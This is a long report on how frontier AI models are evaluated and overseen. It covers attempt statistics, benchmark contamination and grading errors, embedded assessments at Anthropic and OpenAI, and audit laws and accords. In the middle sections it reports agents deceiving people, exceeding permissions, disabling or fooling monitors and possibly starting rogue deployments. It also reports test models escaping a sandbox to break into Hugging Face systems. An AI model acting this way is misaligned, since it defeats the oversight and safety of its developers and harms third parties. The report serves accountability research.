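A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is the figure that matters for a patient attacker. For someone who relies on a model for routine work, the relevant figure is the chance that it succeeds every time. A model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten tasks right in a row.

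Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both figures for 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their test has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, they calculated how often a model would be right at least once, and how often it would be right every time, if it gave 16 answers to a family, four for each version.

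| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 answers | Right in all 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points when every answer must be right. The two models would look almost identical if a report gave only the chance of at least one success. The scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development.

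Assuming that attempts are independent can also be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a 68.7% chance of answering a prompt correctly on each try, so if tries were independent, it would succeed at least once in four tries 99% of the time. The actual figure was 83.6%, because the model kept failing the same prompts. Similarly, a model with an average success rate of 10% might always solve one task in ten and never solve the others, in which case ten tries would be no better than one. To estimate what a patient attacker could do, readers need the results for each task, not just the average.

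### Contamination

Searching the training data for the test questions can reveal contamination, but outside evaluators rarely have access to that data. They can instead reword the questions and see whether the score falls, or measure how much probability the model assigns to the original wording. The second method requires token probabilities, which most models available only through a developer's interface do not provide, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026).

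Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes only limited differences between the two on recent cybersecurity benchmarks. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out contamination for any particular test or model.

The most direct way to check whether a model has already seen a test's tasks is to ask it what it remembers. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from public software projects. It gave models a task's identification number and a few fragments of the problem, but no access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall specific parts of the solution or its tests for more than 18%.

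OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the effect on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, contamination added 6.2 points to its score. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of them reproduced details of some tasks or solutions word for word, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

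Private questions reduce the risk but are expensive to write. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, offered $500,000 in prizes for the best 550 questions, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. That is about $900 per question before checking costs. Even easy questions take a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues wrote 1,575 prompts, collected 1,260 answers from people, audited the prompts for mistakes, and then discarded almost two-thirds of them. They published 112 of the remaining prompts and kept the other 432 private.

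Private test questions may not stay private. An evaluator who tests a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so their secrecy depends on the developer agreeing not to keep them. Replacing the questions regularly helps, but the evaluator must pay for new ones, measure a new human baseline and show that the new version is as difficult as the old one. A government could spread that cost across many models. NIST has launched a program to test models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

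There are cheaper ways to deal with contamination. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic has left coding tasks that its models seemed to have memorized out of its main scores. This reduces the effect of memorization on the score, but other developers may remove different tasks, which would make their scores no longer directly comparable. Evaluators can also generate new questions automatically, though someone still has to check that the generated answers are right. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that models were much worse at guessing missing parts of such questions than of older public ones, which suggests less contamination.

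### Errors in grading

A faulty test can fail a correct answer. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious flaws. Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. A model without inside knowledge would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%. The best models were already close to that limit, so their slow progress was a poor measure of their real ability.

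OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some of the flaws raised scores instead, because weak tests accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied answers from the projects' revision histories.

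VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports another audit, in which Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's automated tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has a competing benchmark to promote, but its finding is broadly consistent with OpenAI's.

False passes matter most when a model rarely succeeds, as often happens in tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model really solves 10% of tasks, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct answers and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones. The reported score will be 14% (9.5% + 4.5%), and almost a third of the apparent successes will be false. If the model really solves 90%, the reported score will be 86%, a much smaller relative error.

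Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade written answers. Kelly and colleagues graded with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used Claude Fable 5.2 to review the answers Gemini had marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of these, or 0.3% of all answers, as possibly right. This error rate is low, but the review did not cover answers Gemini had marked right, so it does not measure how many wrong answers Gemini accepted.

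An AI grader also adds uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals miss, because a different grader, or the same one with different instructions, would give different marks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide. Grading more answers does not solve this problem. If a grader is too lenient, grading 10,000 answers narrows the interval but leaves the estimate too high. Evaluators should have people check a random sample of both passes and failures, and should compare several graders.

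### What a report must state

Readers can make these checks only if the report provides the necessary details, and most reports do not. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and found that:

- 18.4% gave the date of the test;
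- 21.2% of those testing models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on;
- 5.6% of those testing models that can use tools said whether the model had any;
- 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their main model.

These papers are mostly not safety evaluations, but the wider public record has similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* gathered 101,955 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsider supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer supplied none. Many of the results come from leaderboards, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

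Outside confirmation is also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When different organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

The safety reports from spring 2025 were among the most detailed of their time, but Reed and colleagues found that none fully described its elicitation methods or gave an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks. Each report also left out something that another included. For example, only Google DeepMind gave intervals for its scores on the Virology Capabilities Test.

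A test's format can affect whether one model appears to improve on another. OpenAI used a version of the virology test that asks for a single correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's harder version, which asks for every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Apart from the terms of the evaluator's contract, a report needs to state the following before outsiders can check its results:

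| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the test dates and any differences from the released model |
| Access | Which safeguards were on, and what the evaluator could see and change |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, reasoning settings, computing limits, time spent and whether scores were still rising |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether the score counts the average, any success or success every time |
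| Baseline | Who took part, how many there were, and whether they had the same questions, format and tools |
| Intervals | The raw counts, the number of independent groups of tasks, the method and any known grading errors |
| Exclusions | Every task or run left out, how refusals and cheating counted, and the score with them included |

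## Working inside the company and publishing the findings

Even a complete test report may cover only the model and not the company that built it. In 2026 some evaluators began doing embedded assessments, in which outsiders get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Banking, nuclear power and meat production already have on-site inspections, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

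### Why evaluators moved inside

Tests of a finished model take place shortly before its release, when the developer's staff may already have been using it for a long time. Apollo Research points out that some of the most serious failures could happen during this internal use. For example, a model might start unauthorized copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor.

The danger also depends on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitors cover all its AI agents and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator who can only send questions to the model cannot observe either. Inside the company, evaluators can also study records of the model's everyday work, which can show how it behaves outside tests. This matters because a model may act differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Outside testers also often share a single connection and quickly reach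 its usage cap, according to Axios.

Charnock and colleagues add that on-site evaluators can follow up unexpected findings more easily, and that sensitive material can stay in the building. But evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and the company may worry about what else they will find. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, and making them wait before taking certain other jobs.

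### The Frontier Risk Report

METR did most of the year's first major assessment of companies from outside. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

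METR found that the agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behavior, but the monitors varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool some of them.

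According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The conclusion covers only the agents of early 2026, and METR expected the danger to grow within months. METR also thought monitoring was likely to work because the best models still had to write out their reasoning on hard problems. AISI has since found that models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

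METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their secrets could appear in the public version. They saw a draft of that version a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR now prefers periodic assessments of whole companies to assessments of single models at launch, at least for the risk that models pursue goals of their own. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

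### The Hugging Face incident and the September pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models internally in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems. The models got around its limits on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders might have found the weakness in the sandbox, but only with access to OpenAI's internal systems.

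METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the agents' behavior. They worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

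Lack of access to the model seriously limited METR and Redwood. They could study what the agents had done, but they could not replay the incident under different conditions, as Anthropic did with one of its own incidents, so they had no direct way to test what would make the model do it again.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

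### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

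METR had already started its first assessment under high access on August 12. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews with employees. METR also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

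METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

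Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

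### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A company can't easily dismiss a finding that contradicts a specific claim it has made. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing specific claims to assess risks from scheming.

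Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR will have access to checkpoints from the run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records. Within those limits, it can set its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

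Goodfire's assessment is less like an independent check. Its researchers will analyze the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work. It also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

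The table compares three of the arrangements in more detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Staff | Six people | Six people | OpenAI approves each person |
| Systems seen | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, saved training versions, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, past records and safety documents |
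| Talks with employees | About 15 interviews in the first assessment | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must inform OpenAI before substantive talks with others | None mentioned in the published terms |
| Payment | None for the first assessment; free tokens | Computing supplied; fee unclear | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the first report; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable; Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |
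| Editorial control | METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations | Transluce, except for results about internal-only models |
| Escalation | Unclear | OpenAI's protocols include dispute resolution | OpenAI's contact, then its executives and a board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

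Apollo's pilot is the largest of the three in staff time. If all six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 104 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's first assessment at Anthropic. The extra time does not make up for Apollo's narrower access, because Apollo could spend months on the training records and still be unable to say how OpenAI's agents behave in daily use.

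The restriction on internal-only models defeats part of the purpose of working inside a company. Transluce can examine at least one model the public has never used, but can publish results only about released models. If the unreleased model were the most deceptive, the public report could not include that result. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority should learn of the problem, but everyone else would have to trust the committee to act on it.

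### Talking to employees

Interviews help evaluators learn what the documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees can repeat rumors or misunderstand a system, so evaluators need a way to verify what they hear.

Under OpenAI's solution, formal attestation, Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The attestation rule should keep false rumors out of the report, but it could also keep out a true account of a problem that left no written record. An employee who wants to raise such a problem but is not on the approved list also cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo until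 Apollo involves OpenAI.

A dispute in October may already have made employees more cautious. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

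The two sides also disagree about the role of contact with METR in the dismissals. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules prohibit. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the messages and the policies.

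The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say little. Clear written rules and protection for people who follow them would help. For example, a company could authorize staff in advance to answer any question within an assessment's scope.

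### Proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an organization that sets standards for third-party evaluators, responded to the September pledges with an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and offer no reward that depends on the findings.
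2. Each developer embeds several organizations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they publish them.
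5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the fifth condition. It falls short of the third, because a right to remove any non-public information is much broader than a right to protect critical interests. OpenAI does well on the second condition because four organizations are working on different questions. It does less well on access, and the bar on Transluce's results about internal-only models conflicts with the third condition. Transluce also has something to lose from an unflattering report because it has not yet settled the details of the 2027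 assessment with OpenAI.

The letter also cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators work. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot, which should make the pilot easier to compare with others. But evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and using it can reveal poor terms without forcing the developer to improve them.

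Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with current arrangements.

| Question | Recommendation | Current arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them, and model alignment | OpenAI's pilots mainly cover alignment and monitoring; METR's first report from Anthropic is about the speed of research |
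| How to gather information? | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | METR comes close at Anthropic; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests, and Transluce will publish the decisions |
| How long? | Continuously | Anthropic's arrangement is ongoing; the Apollo and Transluce pilots have fixed lengths |
| When? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI were a targeted investigation |
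| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | Transluce has agreed terms on access and payment, but its announcement mentions no legal protection |
| How to publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights | Apollo plans two reports; Anthropic's redaction rights are broad |
| Where to take serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government | Transluce can reach a board committee |

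Continuous assessment is probably the most important of these recommendations. A six-week review covers only those six weeks, and a new model or a change to the monitors can make it out of date. Continuous assessment also makes it harder for a company to prepare for a visit. However, evaluators get to know the staff better, which can make it harder for them to stay independent.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

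Many safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx objected that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but also thought the pilots fell well short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had promised.

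OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are a reasonable defense of starting with a pilot, but they don't show that the access is employee-like. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that standard.

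The dispute grew in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

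Chen used the word "initial", so access may broaden later, and it is too early to call the pilot a failure. But if Meinke's description is accurate and nothing changes, Apollo could test at most the claim about training, and only for part of one model. It could not check whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. Apollo's right to explain these limitations publicly is valuable because an incomplete assessment might otherwise look like a clean result.

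### Closeness without evidence

Embedding could also bring evaluators closer to a company without giving the public better evidence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

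These ties do not seem to have made METR reluctant to criticize Anthropic, since its reviews do not mostly support the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

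Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public August report described AI's speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using one of the indicators in that version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was technically consistent with the private estimate, but it sounded more certain than the company was. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published report.

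These cases are good evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a finding threatened a major release or if Anthropic threatened to end its access. METR has admitted that preserving working relationships affected the design of its spring report and some decisions about what to include.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states it in the title, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, so its social ties matter more than they would if the evidence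 were public.

A second organization, without those ties, could examine the same unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to accept a finding they cannot check, and if they disagreed, readers would at least know that the hidden evidence was open to dispute. Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

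## From findings to decisions

Evaluators without legal powers depend on developers to act on what they find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026) is a large study of whether developers do so. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

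### Whether developers respond

The researchers kept only adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under developers' safety frameworks. Of the 211 that remained, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly announced it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

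They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may make developers look less responsive than they are. A company that fixes a problem quietly, or announces a fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem, counts as not having responded. For example, if SecureBio's tests had found GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals too weak and OpenAI had strengthened them during the study period without publicly crediting SecureBio, the researchers would have recorded no response. Companies can have good reasons to stay silent, since describing a fix may show attackers what to try on models that lack it.

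Public evidence can also make developers look more responsive than they are. A company may credit an outsider for a change it had already planned, and a safeguard it announces may not work. The study could count only published findings, and evaluators who want to preserve working relationships may not publish the findings that companies least want to act on.

These uncertainties are large. If companies quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. If they would have made 10 of the 25 documented changes anyway, outside findings prompted only 15 changes, a rate of 8%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies rarely show how they respond than that they rarely respond.

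*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* predicts that even developers' own test results will have little effect on safeguards or release decisions. OpenAI's delay of Astra after its cybersecurity tests is a counterexample, but OpenAI was acting on its own finding rather than a third party's.

The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. For instance, a developer might have to answer every serious finding within a fixed time and let the evaluator test the fix. This rule would demand less of companies than a full audit, and outsiders would know what happened to each finding.

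### Legal duties in Europe and Illinois

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree, under Appendix 3.5, to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks it has already assessed. The only other exception is for a developer that searched early, for example through a public call, and failed to find a qualified evaluator. That developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

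Both exceptions could apply widely. The first depends on a comparison the developer makes itself, and the second is easier to use while there are few evaluators. A company can also decline to sign the code and show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with those of California and New York, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

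Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Because training methods keep improving, a very capable model could fall below the computing limit. The main conditions are as follows:

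- neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result;
- the auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models;
- the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises;
- the report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls;
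- the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The audit covers compliance with the act, which mainly requires a developer to write a safety framework, follow it, and report honestly on its models and their risks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing, and an auditor could complete the audit without testing any models.

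The state may not see the full report either, because the act only requires the developer to give a redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failing would need another way to find out.

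The first audits may also reveal little. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so the auditor may have only a short record to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that. Only the attorney general can sue. Publicity from an unfavorable audit may do more damage than the penalty, especially if customers or insurers read the audit.

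A developer can also comply by following federal rules that the Illinois agency has designated as equivalent. These rules must require independent audits, and breaking them would violate the Illinois act. The exception lets companies avoid duplicate audits if Congress passes a similar law. It probably would not cover a voluntary promise to the White House.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House released a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

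| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

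Some of the companies' commitments are firmer than others. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor", but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. They also agreed to introduce controls that monitor models' alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of that kind describes the Hugging Face incident well, but an auditor who checked only those controls would learn little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

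As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about eleven weeks, so an audit of the same length starting that day would end in mid-March, more than six weeks after the board committee was due to meet. The committee would have to review compliance without the auditor's conclusions.

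Desai (2026) objects in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could give a narrow task to a firm that helped design its controls, another could submit to a thorough investigation, and both would have kept the promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the objection is sound. OpenAI's four embedded pilots, which it counts towards the accord, already differ greatly in independence and access.

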